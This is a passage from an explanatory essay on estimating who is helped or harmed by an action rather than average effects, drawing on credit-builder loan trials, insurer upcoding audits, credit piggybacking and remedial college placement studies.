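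Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, find that a common medical statistic, the "number needed to treat", relies on this assumption. Researchers usually define it as the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one more bad outcome, and calculate it as 1 divided by the average effect. For the first mix this gives 1/0.15, or about seven credit lines for each default prevented. The line actually prevents one default for every 3.3 people who open it, but it also causes some, so it takes about seven lines to reduce the *total* number of defaults by one.

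A lender can reasonably assume that some actions cause no harm. For example, a free half-hour lesson on reading a bank statement is unlikely to push anyone into default. But a credit line gives people more money to spend, so the lender would need evidence that nobody misuses it.

### What one recorded feature adds

Suppose the lender also knows who was already in debt before the experiment. Half of the first mix was.

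| | No debt | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Improved by the line | 280 | 20 |
| Harmed by the line | 20 | 130 |
| Repay either way | 150 | 250 |
| Default either way | 50 | 100 |
| **Total** | **500** | **500** |
| Repay with the line | 430 (86%) | 270 (54%) |
| Repay without the line | 170 (34%) | 380 (76%) |
| Improved, possible range | 260 to 330 | 0 to 120 |
| Harmed, possible range | 0 to 70 | 110 to 230 |

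The lender can't see the first four rows, but it can estimate the two repayment rates for each group and work out the ranges from them. Across the groups, the line improves between 260 and 450 people, or 26% to 45% of applicants. It harms between 110 and 300, or at least 11%. The lender couldn't rule out that the line was harmless without the information about debt.

The lower limits rise because the line helps one group on average and hurts the other, and these effects no longer cancel. The upper limit on the improved share stays at 45% because the number of people who would default without the line sets it in both groups, and the two numbers still add up to 450. Splitting applicants by how steady their wages are, as in the earlier example, would prove harm to only 5% of them, and splitting them by birth month would probably prove harm to none.

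Knowing about debt also helps the lender judge individuals. For an applicant who had no debt, opened the line and repaid, the chance that she would otherwise have defaulted is now between 60% and 77%. For one who was in debt, it is at most 44%. The lender could say that the debt-free applicant probably improved and the one in debt probably didn't. But if it counted every debt-free applicant who repaid as improved, it would misjudge 150 of the 430.

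Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calculates bounds on the share harmed for each set of recorded features, averages them, and proves that the same data can't support a narrower range. The data give an exact share harmed only if, for almost everyone, the recorded features perfectly predict the outcome with the action or the outcome without it. In one of his simulations, the possible share harmed ranges from 0% to 50% when the features predict nothing, and narrows towards 25% as they become more predictive.

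Kallus also applies the method to a French experiment that gave unemployed people standard benefits, public counselling or private counselling and recorded who found work within six months. Replacing private counselling with public would slightly raise the average chance of finding work, but some people who would find work with private counselling would not find it with public. The lower limit on the share harmed in this way is zero when the calculation ignores the job seekers' features, but above zero when it includes them, even after allowing for sampling error. The features were only weakly informative, and nobody can say exactly who would be harmed. Kallus suggests starting with groups for whom the average effect is zero or negative.

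Knowing part of the causal graph can tighten such bounds further, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026). The individualized confidence used in improvement-focused recourse is even more precise, but only because it assumes every equation in the causal model is known.

### Learning from what people choose

People may know things about themselves that the lender doesn't record, and their choices can reveal some of this. In the second mix, for instance, repayment is 70% if everyone or nobody opens the line, but 85% if applicants choose freely and only those it would harm decline.

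If the line had no effect on anybody, 70% would repay however people chose, but 85% repay. That is 15 points higher than if nobody had opened a line, so the line must improve at least 15% of applicants. It is also 15 points higher than if everybody had opened one, so at least 15% must have avoided default by not opening one. Here both minimums equal the true shares. Mueller and Pearl describe a related test of the assumption that an action never harms anyone. If that assumption holds, the rate of good outcomes when people choose freely must lie between the rate if everybody took the action and the rate if nobody did. Here 85% is outside that range, so the line must harm someone.

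The main example is an invented drug for a deadly disease. In an experiment, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the figures are the same for men and women. A survey then finds that 70% of each sex choose to take the drug. The survival rate is 70% both for men who take it and for men who don't. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

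For men, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. The men who avoided the drug and survived are 30% × 70% = 21% of all men. The experiment shows that exactly 21% of men survive without the drug, so they must all be among the avoiders. Every man who chose the drug would have died without it.
2. The men who chose the drug and survived are 70% × 70% = 49% of all men. That is everyone who survives with the drug, so every man who avoided it would have died if he had taken it.
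3. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and would kill 21%.

The same steps for women show that the drug saves 28% and kills none. The experiment alone could not have revealed this difference.

Mueller and Pearl picked these numbers to give exact answers, but real data usually leave a range. The reasoning also assumes that the experiment and the survey cover the same kind of people, and that a treatment works the same way whether someone chooses it or a researcher assigns it. Dawid and Senn find this very hard to believe in practice. They cite TARGET, a large arthritis trial in which some clinics compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others with ibuprofen. The two halves of the trial followed nearly identical procedures, but their patients differed from the start, and even the results for patients on lumiracoxib differed. A lender would have more reason to worry, because someone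 who receives a card in an experiment may use it quite differently from someone who applied for it to get a loan.

### Whether a decision should depend on these numbers

Dawid and Senn argue that even if the lender knew what share of people its rule improved and harmed, it should ignore those shares when choosing the rule. In their view, a doctor should compare a patient's chance of recovery with and without a treatment, given everything recorded about him, and choose whichever gives the higher chance. No other rule based on the same information leads to more recoveries.

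Dawid and Senn illustrate the danger with the men in Mueller and Pearl's example. A cautious doctor might treat a man only if the chance of saving him is more than three times the chance of killing him. Since 49% is less than three times 21%, no man would get the drug, and 21% would survive instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn chose the weight of three themselves, and they mention that Mueller and Pearl used a weight of two in an earlier argument, at which the men would still be treated. But any weight above one can lead to more deaths. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) likewise concludes that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the policy the counterfactual approach recommends.

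Mueller and Pearl think the average leaves out something that matters to patients. Suppose a drug relieves pain, and 10% of patients die with it and 10% die without it. The drug might have no effect on who dies, or it might save 10% and kill a different 10%. They expect everyone to accept the drug in the first case, but only people in severe pain or desperate for a cure to risk it in the second. Dawid and Senn's rule treats the two cases alike, because in both a patient's chance of dying is 10% with or without the drug.

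So the disagreement is partly about values. Someone who thinks a death caused by a drug is worse than a death the drug failed to prevent has a reason to keep a separate count of the people it kills. A lender that cares only about its money has no such reason, because it loses the same amount whether or not its rule caused the default. A regulator might think an applicant whom the rule pushed into default has a complaint that other defaulters don't.

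Suppose the regulator counts each harm twice. In the first mix, the improved share is 15 points more than the harmed share h, so its net score for the line is

(15 + h) − 2h = 15 − h.

Since h could be anywhere from 0 to 30, the score could be anywhere from +15 to −15, and the regulator can't tell whether the line does more good than harm. Once debt is recorded, the regulator can tell this for each group without knowing h. Among people without debt, the line improves at least four times as many as it harms, and among people in debt it harms more than it improves. The average effect in each group supports the same conclusion, so Dawid and Senn would recommend the same policy.

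Both sides see the value of recording more. Mueller and Pearl want doctors to look for a marker that identifies the men the drug would kill, because sparing them would raise survival to 70%. Dawid and Senn reply that in this example a doctor can simply ask each man whether he wants the drug. No man who wants it would survive without it, and no man who doesn't want it would survive if he took it.

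In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid also raises a deeper objection, calling Pearl's approach to choosing whom to treat "utterly meaningless". He and Senn doubt there is any fact about what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment, unless the world is fully deterministic. If they are right, even complete data couldn't separate the applicants who improved from those who would have repaid anyway, and anyone holding the individual view would have to compare chances instead.

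The argument about lost lives concerns which treatment to choose. It is less relevant to whether an applicant gamed a score, because that is usually a question about something she has already done. A lender could choose its rule by the average effect and still want to know how many people that rule had harmed.

### Ranking who games most

Auditors may not need to know exactly who gamed if they can find out who gamed most. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) tries to do this for American health insurers. The government pays insurers more for patients with more diagnoses, and some insurers report illnesses that their patients don't have. This practice, called upcoding, costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year.

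In their model, an insurer whose patients have a true diagnosis rate d* reports whatever rate d gives the largest value of

R(d) − λ·c(d − d*).

R is the payment and c is the cost of exaggerating. The gaming deterrence parameter, λ, is how heavily that cost weighs on the insurer, so a lower λ means more gaming.

An auditor can't work out λ from the reported rate alone. In one of the paper's examples, the payment is proportional to d and the cost is the square of the exaggeration. The first insurer has a λ of 10 and healthy patients, 5% of whom have the disease, and reports 10%. The second has a λ of 30 and sicker patients, 12% of whom have the disease, and reports about 14%. An auditor who looked only at reported rates would suspect the second, although the first exaggerates three times as much. Without the true rates, the auditor can work out only a minimum for each λ. Those minimums are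 5 and 3.66, so the second insurer would still wrongly look like the worse offender.

Chang and colleagues prove that the auditor can still rank the insurers by estimating what each would report for the *same* patients. The insurer that would report more has the lower λ. The estimate works only if the recorded data capture every difference between the insurers' patients that affects diagnosis, and if similar patients can be found at each insurer. In simulations with 20 insurers whose patients differed greatly, seven audits guided by the best version of this method found 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a standard method that looks for unusual records.

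They then tried the method on records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Data from private insurers weren't widely available, so they compared US states instead. Using the demographic details and 2018 diagnoses of 37,893 patients, they compared how often healthcare providers in each state diagnosed diabetes in 2019. Nobody knew the true ranking, so they checked whether the states the method ranked as worse offenders had more for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of encouraging upcoding.

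| State-level measure | Correlation with gaming rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit share of outpatient physical therapy and speech pathology providers | 0.294 | 0.036 |
| Number of for-profit hospitals per non-profit hospital | 0.272 | 0.053 |
| For-profit share of hospices | 0.232 | 0.101 |
| Share of providers that are ambulatory surgery centres | 0.222 | 0.118 |
| For-profit share of hospitals | 0.222 | 0.118 |

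These are the five strongest positive correlations out of 104 measures. Even if none of the measures were related to the ranking, we would still expect about five to have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Chang and colleagues call the study exploratory and acknowledge that many of the correlations aren't statistically significant. The results fit the suspicion about for-profit providers but are weak evidence for it.

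The method also assumes that gaming explains every difference that remains after adjusting for patients' recorded features. If doctors in one state test more people for diabetes, they will find more real cases, and the method would count the extra cases as gaming. Chang and colleagues mention quality of care as one of the factors they leave out.

This assumption is even harder to accept for borrowers because the same action can affect them differently. Suppose two credit counsellors have clients with identical files, and after advice 60% of the first counsellor's clients clear the lender's cutoff, compared with 40% of the second's. The method would rank the first counsellor as more inclined to game. But perhaps more of her clients opened a credit line because more of them are paid late, which their files don't record. Their repayment may have improved along with their scores. The method can't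 detect this because it doesn't use repayment data.

The lender could compare repayment among the two counsellors' clients, but the averages wouldn't show whether any particular client had improved. Chang and colleagues worry that rankings like theirs could lead to false accusations, especially against people with little power to answer them. They suggest that auditors first run the method alongside their existing checks without acting on its results.

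## Evidence from credit-builder loans

The credit line in the running example is invented, but people do use credit-builder loans to raise their credit scores. Banks and credit unions sell these loans to people with poor credit histories or none. *Credit building or credit crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of them.

### A loan that works like a savings plan

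The St. Louis Community Credit Union, where the trial took place, puts the $600 loan into a locked account instead of giving it to the borrower at the start. Each month for a year, she pays about $54 and the credit union immediately releases $50 to her ordinary savings account. By the end of the year she has paid about $648 and received $600, so the loan has cost her about $48.

The credit union takes no risk, because it holds the money throughout. But it reports the payments to the three main American credit bureaus, which keep people's credit files, as if this were an ordinary instalment loan. If a borrower pays 30 days late, the credit union reports that too, then uses the money it holds to close the loan. The late payment stays on the borrower's file for seven years. About 40% of borrowers in the trial paid more than 30 days late at least once.

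Unlike a new credit card, this loan doesn't give a borrower extra money to spend, so it can't cover her bills when her pay is late. It could still make her a better borrower by giving her practice or savings, or a worse one by taking $54 that she needed for another bill.

### The trial and its average result

In late 2014 and early 2015, the researchers found 1,531 members of the credit union who were interested in the loan. Nearly a fifth had no credit score. The rest averaged about 560, compared with a national average of about 700. Most members had less than $54 in their credit union accounts.

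The researchers randomly assigned 789 members to a group that could open the loan immediately. They told the other 742 to complete a free online course in personal finance first, which took about 50 minutes. Staff often waived this requirement and only six people started the course, so the lessons can hardly have affected the results. But the extra step discouraged people. Within 18 months, 30% of the first group had taken the loan, compared with 12% of the second.

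Burke and colleagues then compared the two groups' credit reports after about 6, 12 and 18 months. Among members who already had a score, easier access to the loan lowered it by an average of 1.9 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Easier access also raised the chance of having a score by 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so neither result is distinguishable from zero.

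These are average effects of the *offer*, and most members in both groups never took the loan. Dividing by the 18-percentage-point difference in take-up gives an estimate of the loan's effect on those who borrowed only because of the easier offer. This changes the estimate from −1.9 points to about −11, with a plausible range of about −41 to +19. So the trial shows fairly precisely that the offer did little to the average score, but the loan's average effect on borrowers is much less certain.

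### How a causal forest looks for differences

An average effect near zero could mean that the loan did nothing or that gains for some people cancelled out losses for others. To find out which, Burke and colleagues used a causal forest, a method that uses people's recorded characteristics to find groups with different effects.

The forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree starts with a large group of people and tries splitting it in two in different ways, such as by age or savings. In each half, it estimates the offer's effect by comparing people who got the easier offer with people who didn't, and it keeps the split where the two effects differ most. Suppose the offer raises scores by 4 points among younger members and 2 among older ones, but raises them by 15 among people without debts and lowers them by 15 among people with debts. The tree then splits on debt and looks for further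 splits inside each half.

A single tree's splits can easily reflect chance patterns rather than real differences. The forest therefore grows many trees on different random parts of the data. Each tree usually uses some people's data to choose the splits and other people's data to measure the effects. To predict the effect on one member, the forest compares people who had the easier offer with people who didn't, giving most weight to those who often land in the same final group as her.

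The forest estimates conditional average effects, with the advantage that researchers don't have to guess in advance which features matter. Burke and colleagues mention that the forest's predictions are also called "individualized treatment effects", but this name is misleading because two people with the same recorded features follow the same path through every tree and get the same prediction, even if the loan would affect them differently.

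Burke and colleagues tested the forest's predictions on people whose data had not gone into those predictions. They also divided members into thirds by predicted effect and measured the actual effect of the offer in each third. In the table, a low p-value means that the forest would be unlikely to do this well if the effect were the same for everyone. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Time since the offer | p-value | Effect on the third predicted to do worst | Effect on the third predicted to do best |
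|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.002 | −10.0 points (4.0) | +6.8 points (3.9) |
| 12 months | 0.10 | −6.1 points (5.3) | +3.2 points (4.4) |
| 18 months | 0.62 | +7.0 points (6.1) | −5.5 points (5.1) |

Effects clearly differed between people at six months and may have differed at twelve. At 18 months the forest detected no differences, and the two thirds had reversed order, but the gap between them was small enough to be due to chance. The differences may have faded once the loans ended, or the later estimates may be too noisy to show them.

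### Who gained and who lost

Instalment borrowing before the trial was the feature most consistently related to the effect. Burke and colleagues measured it by open instalment loans and recent applications for credit. They divided members into thirds on this measure and compared the two randomly assigned groups within each third, so the results below are direct comparisons rather than predictions from the forest. The last column combines ten measures of late payments, defaults and debts sent to collectors over all three credit reports, in standard deviations.

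| Instalment borrowing at the start | Effect on score at 6 months | Effect on score at 12 months | Effect on missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | +15 points (7) | +13 points (7) | +0.03 (0.06) |
| Most | −17 points (6) | −15 points (7) | +0.22 (0.08) |

The rise of 15 points becomes roughly 70 to 80 when scaled up to the people who borrowed. Burke and colleagues calculate that a rise of about that size could cut the interest rate on a four-year car loan from 16.1% to about 14.6%. The same scaling puts the loss in the other group at more than 90 points per borrower.

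The members with the most instalment borrowing seem to have fallen behind mainly on their other loans, since they were no more likely than anyone else to pay the credit-builder loan late. This is odd, because borrowers immediately get back $50 of every $54 they pay on the credit-builder loan. Burke and colleagues think people may overlook future cash shortages or be too confident about coping with them. They asked participants what had happened, but few replied.

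The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. The difference between the two groups' scores remains significant after correcting for the many features the researchers examined. But in an earlier revision of the paper, from October 2020, Burke and colleagues put the six-month effects at +23 and −13. The first version, by Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2019), divided people by whether they had an instalment loan at all, and reported effects of +8 for those without one and −5 for those with one.

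All these estimates exclude members who started without a credit score. Among these members, 47% of those with the easier offer had a score after 18 months, compared with 49% of the others. However, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American regulator that funded the trial, announced in 2020 that the loan could help people without a credit record establish one.

### Three verdicts on the same loan

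The causal-feature rule would count taking the loan as improvement because the loan seems to affect repayment, but the only clear effect was to make some people repay less reliably. One could define the action more narrowly as "taking a credit-builder loan while repaying several other loans", which a lender could check, but the judgment would still be based on a group average.

On average, the loan did not lead to improvement, because missed payments rose by 0.08 standard deviations (standard error 0.04). Miller and colleagues would classify any rule that led to this average response as incentivizing gaming. But under the narrower definition, which requires a rise in the proxy, the response wasn't gaming, because scores didn't rise on average.

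The conclusion changes if we treat each third of members as a separate population. In the third with the most instalment borrowing, scores fell as missed payments rose, so the proxy correctly tracked the true outcome. In the third with the least, scores rose with no detected change in missed payments, which looks like gaming.

Someone who judges each borrower's response separately can't use the trial to do so. Some heavily indebted members may have benefited from the loan, and some members without debts may have missed a payment because of it.

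### Gaming, correction or a small improvement

At least three things could explain why scores rose in the group with the least instalment borrowing, and the explanation may differ from person to person.

One possible explanation is gaming. Scoring formulas give points for having both an instalment loan and a revolving account such as a credit card. In this group, the easier offer raised the share of people with both by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.7). So some members may have gained points because the bureaus list what is really a savings plan as a loan.

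The loan may instead have corrected scores that were too low, as the new card did for the already-qualified borrower. People in this group became somewhat more likely to have another loan from the credit union, but the trial detected no rise in their missed payments. However, their average starting score was about 535, below the sample's average, which suggests that some of them had bad credit histories rather than short ones.

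The loan may also have made these members better borrowers without the improvement being detected. Given the standard error, missed payments in this group could have fallen by as much as 0.09 standard deviations. Because the easier offer led so few people to borrow, a fall of that size, if the loan caused it, would mean a substantial improvement of about half a standard deviation for each additional borrower. Savings were one way the loan might have helped, but the estimated rise in this group's savings was only $15, with a standard error of $136.

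The trial's measure of missed payments can't establish whether borrowers improved or gamed the score, partly because missed payments also feed into the score. The two can therefore move together even if the score is a poor guide to future lending. A new lender also wants to know whether an applicant will repay the loan it makes, which the trial didn't test. Burke and colleagues designed the trial to find out whether credit-builder loans help borrowers, lenders and the credit market, not to detect gaming.

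A lender could separate the three explanations by giving the same new loan to everyone in both randomly assigned groups, whatever their scores, and recording who repays. Suppose that, in general, 60% of people who score 540 repay and 80% of people who score 620 do. Suppose also that a credit-builder loan raises a group's score from 540 to 620.

| Explanation | Repay the new loan without credit building | Repay the new loan after credit building |
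|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 60% | 60% |
| Correction of a low score | 80% | 80% |
| Improvement | 60% | 80% |

The lender needs both columns because it can't tell correction from improvement using only the repayment rate after credit building, or gaming from correction using only the difference between the columns. Real results would probably be less clear. If 70% repaid in both columns, for instance, the loan might have inflated half the scores and corrected the other half. The lender would also need far more borrowers than this trial had, and a longer follow-up, to detect a small improvement.

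### Whether the scores still predict repayment

Burke and colleagues tested whether credit-builder loans make scores less informative. They used scores at 12 months to predict missed payments at 18 months, and checked whether the predictions were worse in the group with the easier offer. They concluded in the 2019 abstract that the loans kept "credit scores' predictive power intact".

The 2020 revision was less reassuring. Burke and colleagues now split people into thirds by instalment borrowing and ran the tests separately on each third. One test measured how often the score ranked a person with fewer missed payments above a person with more, where guessing would give 0.5.

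| Instalment borrowing at the start | Easier offer | Extra step | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Most | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. But a second test also gave weak evidence (p = 0.08) that scores had become less informative for people with the most instalment borrowing. The revised abstract reported "suggestive evidence" that the loan weakens the score's power to predict default in some cases. By 2022, Burke and colleagues had moved the tests to an online appendix, and they cautioned that their data were too limited for firm conclusions.

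The 2022 caution seems right, because six months is a short time for new defaults to appear, and only a minority of even the group with the easier offer took the loan. The tests also can't rule out the kind of gaming that matters here. If credit building raised everyone's score by 15 points without changing how they repay, the score would rank people as before, but every score would be too high.

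### What taking the loan reveals

Sellers of credit-builder loans often advertise by comparing customers' credit scores before and after the loan. These comparisons can mislead, because people choose whether to take the loan. In the trial, after adjusting for starting scores, the scores of people who took the loan rose 11 points more (standard error 3) than the scores of people who didn't. But making the loan easier to take did not raise the average score. Burke and colleagues conclude that the people who take the loan are mostly those whose credit is already recovering.

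This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest. The range for the loan's average effect on borrowers, −41 to +19 points, includes 11, so the loan could explain the whole difference. It could instead have held back people whose scores would have risen faster without it.

If Burke and colleagues are right, a lender that sees a credit-builder loan in an applicant's file can expect her score to keep rising, even where the loan isn't the reason. They suggest that bureaus should list these loans separately so that lenders can use them as a sign. But if lenders began to reward the loan, people whose credit wasn't recovering would have a reason to take it too, and it would become a weaker sign of a rising score. Burke and colleagues consider such changes in demand the biggest open question about whether their results would hold elsewhere.

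The people who took the loan weren't especially likely to benefit from it. The forest's average predicted effect on their scores was −1.3 points in the group with the easier offer and −2.3 in the other, close to the overall estimate of −1.9. In the study by Carneiro and colleagues, men who would gain more from college were more likely to go, but people here don't seem to have sorted themselves that way, at least judging by their recorded features.

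### Authorized users on other people's accounts

A person can also raise her score by becoming an authorized user on someone else's credit card. Experian's *What Is an Authorized User on a Credit Card?* explains that an authorized user usually gets her own card but isn't liable for the payments. A customer who pays to be added to an account to raise her score, which is called paid piggybacking, gets the benefit of the account's history but no card.

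*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) traces piggybacking to a rule meant to help married women, some of whom couldn't get credit because lenders had reported joint accounts only under their husbands' names. Since 1975, American lenders have had to report accounts that a spouse is authorized to use, and to consider that history when the spouse applies for credit. Lenders generally report all authorized users without marking which ones are spouses, so scoring companies can't tell them apart. An account's full history appears in an authorized user's file as soon as that person is added to the account.

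The same entry on a credit report might belong to a wife who has helped pay the bill for 20 years, a student whose parents want her to learn to manage a card, or a customer who has rented a stranger's credit history. Only the last is clearly gaming, but the lender can't tell the three apart.

Avery and colleagues used a national sample of about 300,000 credit records from 2003 and 2004 to build a scoring model like the commercial ones. More than a third of the people they could score had at least one authorized-user account. When they simulated adding an old, well-kept account to people's files, some scores rose substantially, especially for people with few accounts or short histories.

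They also rebuilt the model without any authorized-user accounts. Most scores changed little, but the model predicted repayment slightly less accurately. Ordinary authorized-user accounts therefore seem to contain some useful information, which lenders would lose if they ignored all such accounts to stop piggybacking. The company behind the FICO score compromised by giving these accounts less weight.

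The study's records date from before 2007, when companies began selling piggybacking, so they can't show how well those companies' customers later repaid their debts. Some customers with short credit histories may have been reliable borrowers all along, in which case piggybacking would have corrected their scores.

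## Evidence from remedial courses

Burke and colleagues followed their borrowers for only 18 months, but researchers have followed students in remedial courses for up to six years. These courses teach school-level maths, reading or writing to college students, and they rarely count towards a degree. American community colleges admit almost everyone who applies and judge about 40% of entrants underprepared, according to *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* (Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill, 2024).

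The true outcome here is readiness for college-level work. Colleges can't observe it when a student enrols, so they use a proxy, either a high enough score on a placement test or a pass in the remedial course. A student who passes the course meets the requirement, whether or not she is readier than before.

Readiness is also hard to measure later. Many studies measure college credits and degrees, but a remedial course takes up time that a student could have spent on courses that count toward a degree. She might get better at algebra and still be a semester behind. Grades in the first college-level course are a more direct measure of readiness, but only students who reach that course have one. If remedial courses drove the weakest students out of college, the average grade among the rest would rise even if nobody had learned anything.

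### Comparing students on either side of a cutoff

Comparing remedial students with everyone else would be misleading, because remedial students were less prepared to begin with. Most researchers therefore use regression discontinuity. Suppose a college sends everyone who scores below 50 on a maths test to remedial algebra. Students who score 49 and 50 are nearly identical, but only those with 49 have to take the course. If students' later results jump at 50, the placement is the likely cause.

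In practice, researchers take students within a few points of the cutoff, fit a line to the results on each side, and measure the gap between the lines at the cutoff itself. Scott-Clayton and Rodriguez (2012), in *Development, Discouragement, or Diversion?*, express this gap in potential outcomes, with placement in the remedial course as the action. If c is the cutoff, the gap estimates

E[Y(1) − Y(0) given score = c].

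This is a conditional average effect for students at the cutoff, who are the best prepared of those the college sends to the course. If the course helped students who score 20 and hurt those who score 50, a study of the cutoff at 50 would show only the harm.

The method also assumes that students can't choose which side of the cutoff they land on. If they could retake the test until they passed, those just above 50 would tend to be more determined than those just below. Regression discontinuity therefore works best where students have little chance to game the placement test, which limits what it can show about gaming.

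### Several cutoffs in Tennessee

Tennessee had several levels of remedial course, so researchers could study more than one cutoff. In *Does Remediation Work for All Students?*, Boatman and Long (2010; journal version 2018) studied full-time students under 21 who entered the state's public colleges in autumn 2000. In maths, students who scored 50 or more on an algebra test went into college-level maths, those who scored 28 to 49 went into upper remedial algebra, and those who scored less than 28 went into lower remedial algebra. Students with the lowest scores on the ACT, a college admissions test, took an arithmetic test instead, and those who scored below 30 on it started with remedial arithmetic. Reading and writing each had two remedial levels.

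The table shows the estimated effect of taking the lower course in each pair, for students within five to eight points of the cutoff who followed their placement. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Lower course, compared with the next one up | College credits after three years | Any degree or certificate within six years |
|---|---|---|
| Upper remedial algebra v. college-level maths | −6.4 (2.6) | −23 points (13) |
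| Lower v. upper remedial algebra | −6.8 (2.6) | −12 points (14) |
| Remedial arithmetic v. lower remedial algebra | −3.0 (1.6) | −12 points (10) |
| Upper remedial reading v. college-level reading | −7.4 (1.6) | −13 points (9) |
| Lower v. upper remedial reading | −4.6 (2.6) | −24 points (18) |
| Upper remedial writing v. college-level writing | −5.2 (1.9) | +10 points (11) |
| Lower v. upper remedial writing | −0.4 (2.5) | +31 points (16) |

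Students who just missed the cutoff for college-level courses earned five to seven fewer college credits, about two courses' worth. Their total credits, including remedial ones, hardly changed, so they seem mostly to have taken remedial courses in place of college courses. In every subject, the loss was smaller at the lowest cutoff, and students in the lowest writing course seemed more likely to graduate. Boatman and Long conclude that remedial courses help or hinder students depending on how well prepared they are.

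The evidence for this is suggestive at best. None of the table's estimated effects on degrees is statistically significant at the 5% level, and in reading the estimated loss was larger for the less prepared students. The differences in lost credits are also uncertain. In maths, for example, the gap between the top and bottom cutoffs is 3.4 credits, with a standard error of about 3.1.

The alternative to the course also changes from one cutoff to the next. Students at the top cutoff took either a remedial course or a college-level one, while students at the bottom took one of two remedial courses. So the effects might differ because the courses being compared differ, even if the students would have responded alike to the same courses. The study can't show how the least prepared students would have done if they had gone straight into college-level writing.

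Another problem is that about 87% of the students near the middle maths cutoff ended up in the higher course, and they had better test scores than those in the lower one. Boatman and Long conclude that someone manipulated placement there. State officials told them that counsellors sometimes moved students very close to a cutoff up or down a course, so staff rather than students may have been responsible.

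Students in the lowest writing course later earned grades about half a point higher, on a four-point scale, in their first college-level writing course. But only 522 of the roughly 900 students in this comparison had a grade in that college-level course, and Boatman and Long warn that those who got through the remedial course may have had other strengths.

### Development, discouragement or diversion

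Scott-Clayton and Rodriguez set out three ways a remedial course could affect students. It could develop their skills. It could discourage them, by suggesting that they don't belong in college. Or it could divert them, so that they stay in college just as long but spend some of that time in remedial courses instead of college-level ones.

To see which of these happens, they used records that followed 100,000 students at six community colleges in a large city for three years each. Placement in remedial maths made students near the cutoff 27 percentage points more likely to take remedial maths and 8 points less likely to take college-level maths. It had no detectable effect on how long they stayed in college or whether they graduated. Placement also didn't affect how many students passed the proficiency exam required for graduation, or the scores of the 17% who took it. This looks like diversion,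 with little sign of development or discouragement.

They avoided the usual problem with grades by asking whether each student ever earned at least a B in college-level maths, and recording "no" for students who never took it. Placement in remedial maths lowered the share of students who did so by 2 percentage points. If remedial maths left students' ability unchanged, then about a quarter of the students it kept out of college-level maths would have earned at least a B there. The equivalent share in reading was as high as 70%.

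Scott-Clayton and Rodriguez also tested whether effects differed between students, in a way that avoids Tennessee's problem of changing alternatives. Placement tests are imprecise, so students with the same score can differ a lot in preparation. The researchers used school records to predict each student's risk of dropping out, then estimated effects separately for low-risk and high-risk students near the same cutoffs. Diversion was greatest among the lowest-risk students, and they found no benefit for any risk group.

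The worst results were for students who had passed a difficult writing test but narrowly failed an easier reading test, which suggests that their reading scores were misleadingly low. Placement in remedial reading made these students 8 points more likely to drop out.

Martorell and McFarlin studied more than 250,000 students at public colleges in Texas. According to Scott-Clayton and Rodriguez's summary of the study, remedial placement had no detectable effect on degrees or later earnings, though the earnings estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. It did reduce the credits and years of college that students completed. These losses were smaller where a lower cutoff meant that the students near it were less prepared, but remediation didn't benefit those students either.

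Results from Ohio were more encouraging. Bettinger and Long used the fact that colleges there set different cutoffs, so students with similar scores could need a remedial course at one college but not at another. According to Scott-Clayton and Rodriguez, remediation made students more likely to earn a bachelor's degree within four years. Remedial English made students less likely to drop out in their first year, but remedial maths made them more likely to.

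### Moving students up and down

Many colleges now place students using school grades as well as test scores, an approach called multiple measures assessment. Litschwartz and colleagues combine two randomized trials of this approach, run by the Community College Research Center and the research organization MDRC. The trials covered 29,999 students at 12 community colleges in New York, Minnesota and Wisconsin. Researchers randomly assigned each student to placement by test score alone or by multiple measures, then followed the students for nine semesters.

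The researchers knew where each rule would place every student, so they could identify which students the multiple-measures rule would move up into a college-level course and which it would move down into a remedial one. Frangakis and Rubin call such groups principal strata. Researchers usually can't tell who belongs to each stratum, but here they could. The two rules agreed for 68% of students in English and 81% in maths.

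Students who moved up typically had low test scores but good school grades, while those who moved down had the reverse. Only the New York trial moved anyone down, because the other trial didn't allow it. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan, 2023) reports on the New York trial separately and finds that the students who were moved down did much worse.

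The table shows the effect of using multiple measures on each group, again with standard errors in brackets.

| Group | Students | Passed the first college-level course | College credits | Earned a credential or moved to a four-year college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved up in English | 6,411 | +7.6 points (1.2) | +1.9 (0.7) | +1.6 points (1.0) |
| Moved up in maths | 3,673 | +8.1 points (1.5) | +1.9 (0.9) | +1.5 points (1.5) |
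| Moved down in English | 740 | −7.0 points (3.4) | −3.2 (1.9) | −5.1 points (2.5) |
| Moved down in maths | 944 | −3.4 points (2.9) | −2.2 (1.9) | −0.9 points (2.7) |

Both the students who moved up and those who moved down seem to have done better when they went straight into college-level courses, although the estimates for those who moved down in maths could be due to chance. If multiple measures worked by matching students to the right course, the students who moved down should have gained from the move. Litschwartz and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from giving more students access to college-level courses, rather than from predicting more accurately who would pass.

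Across all 29,999 students, the new rule had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes, so someone who looked only at the average effect would have missed both the gains and the losses.

Moving a student up doesn't teach her anything, so the extra passes probably don't come from improved readiness. They suggest that many students were more prepared than their test scores indicated and could pass a college-level course once they were allowed to take it.

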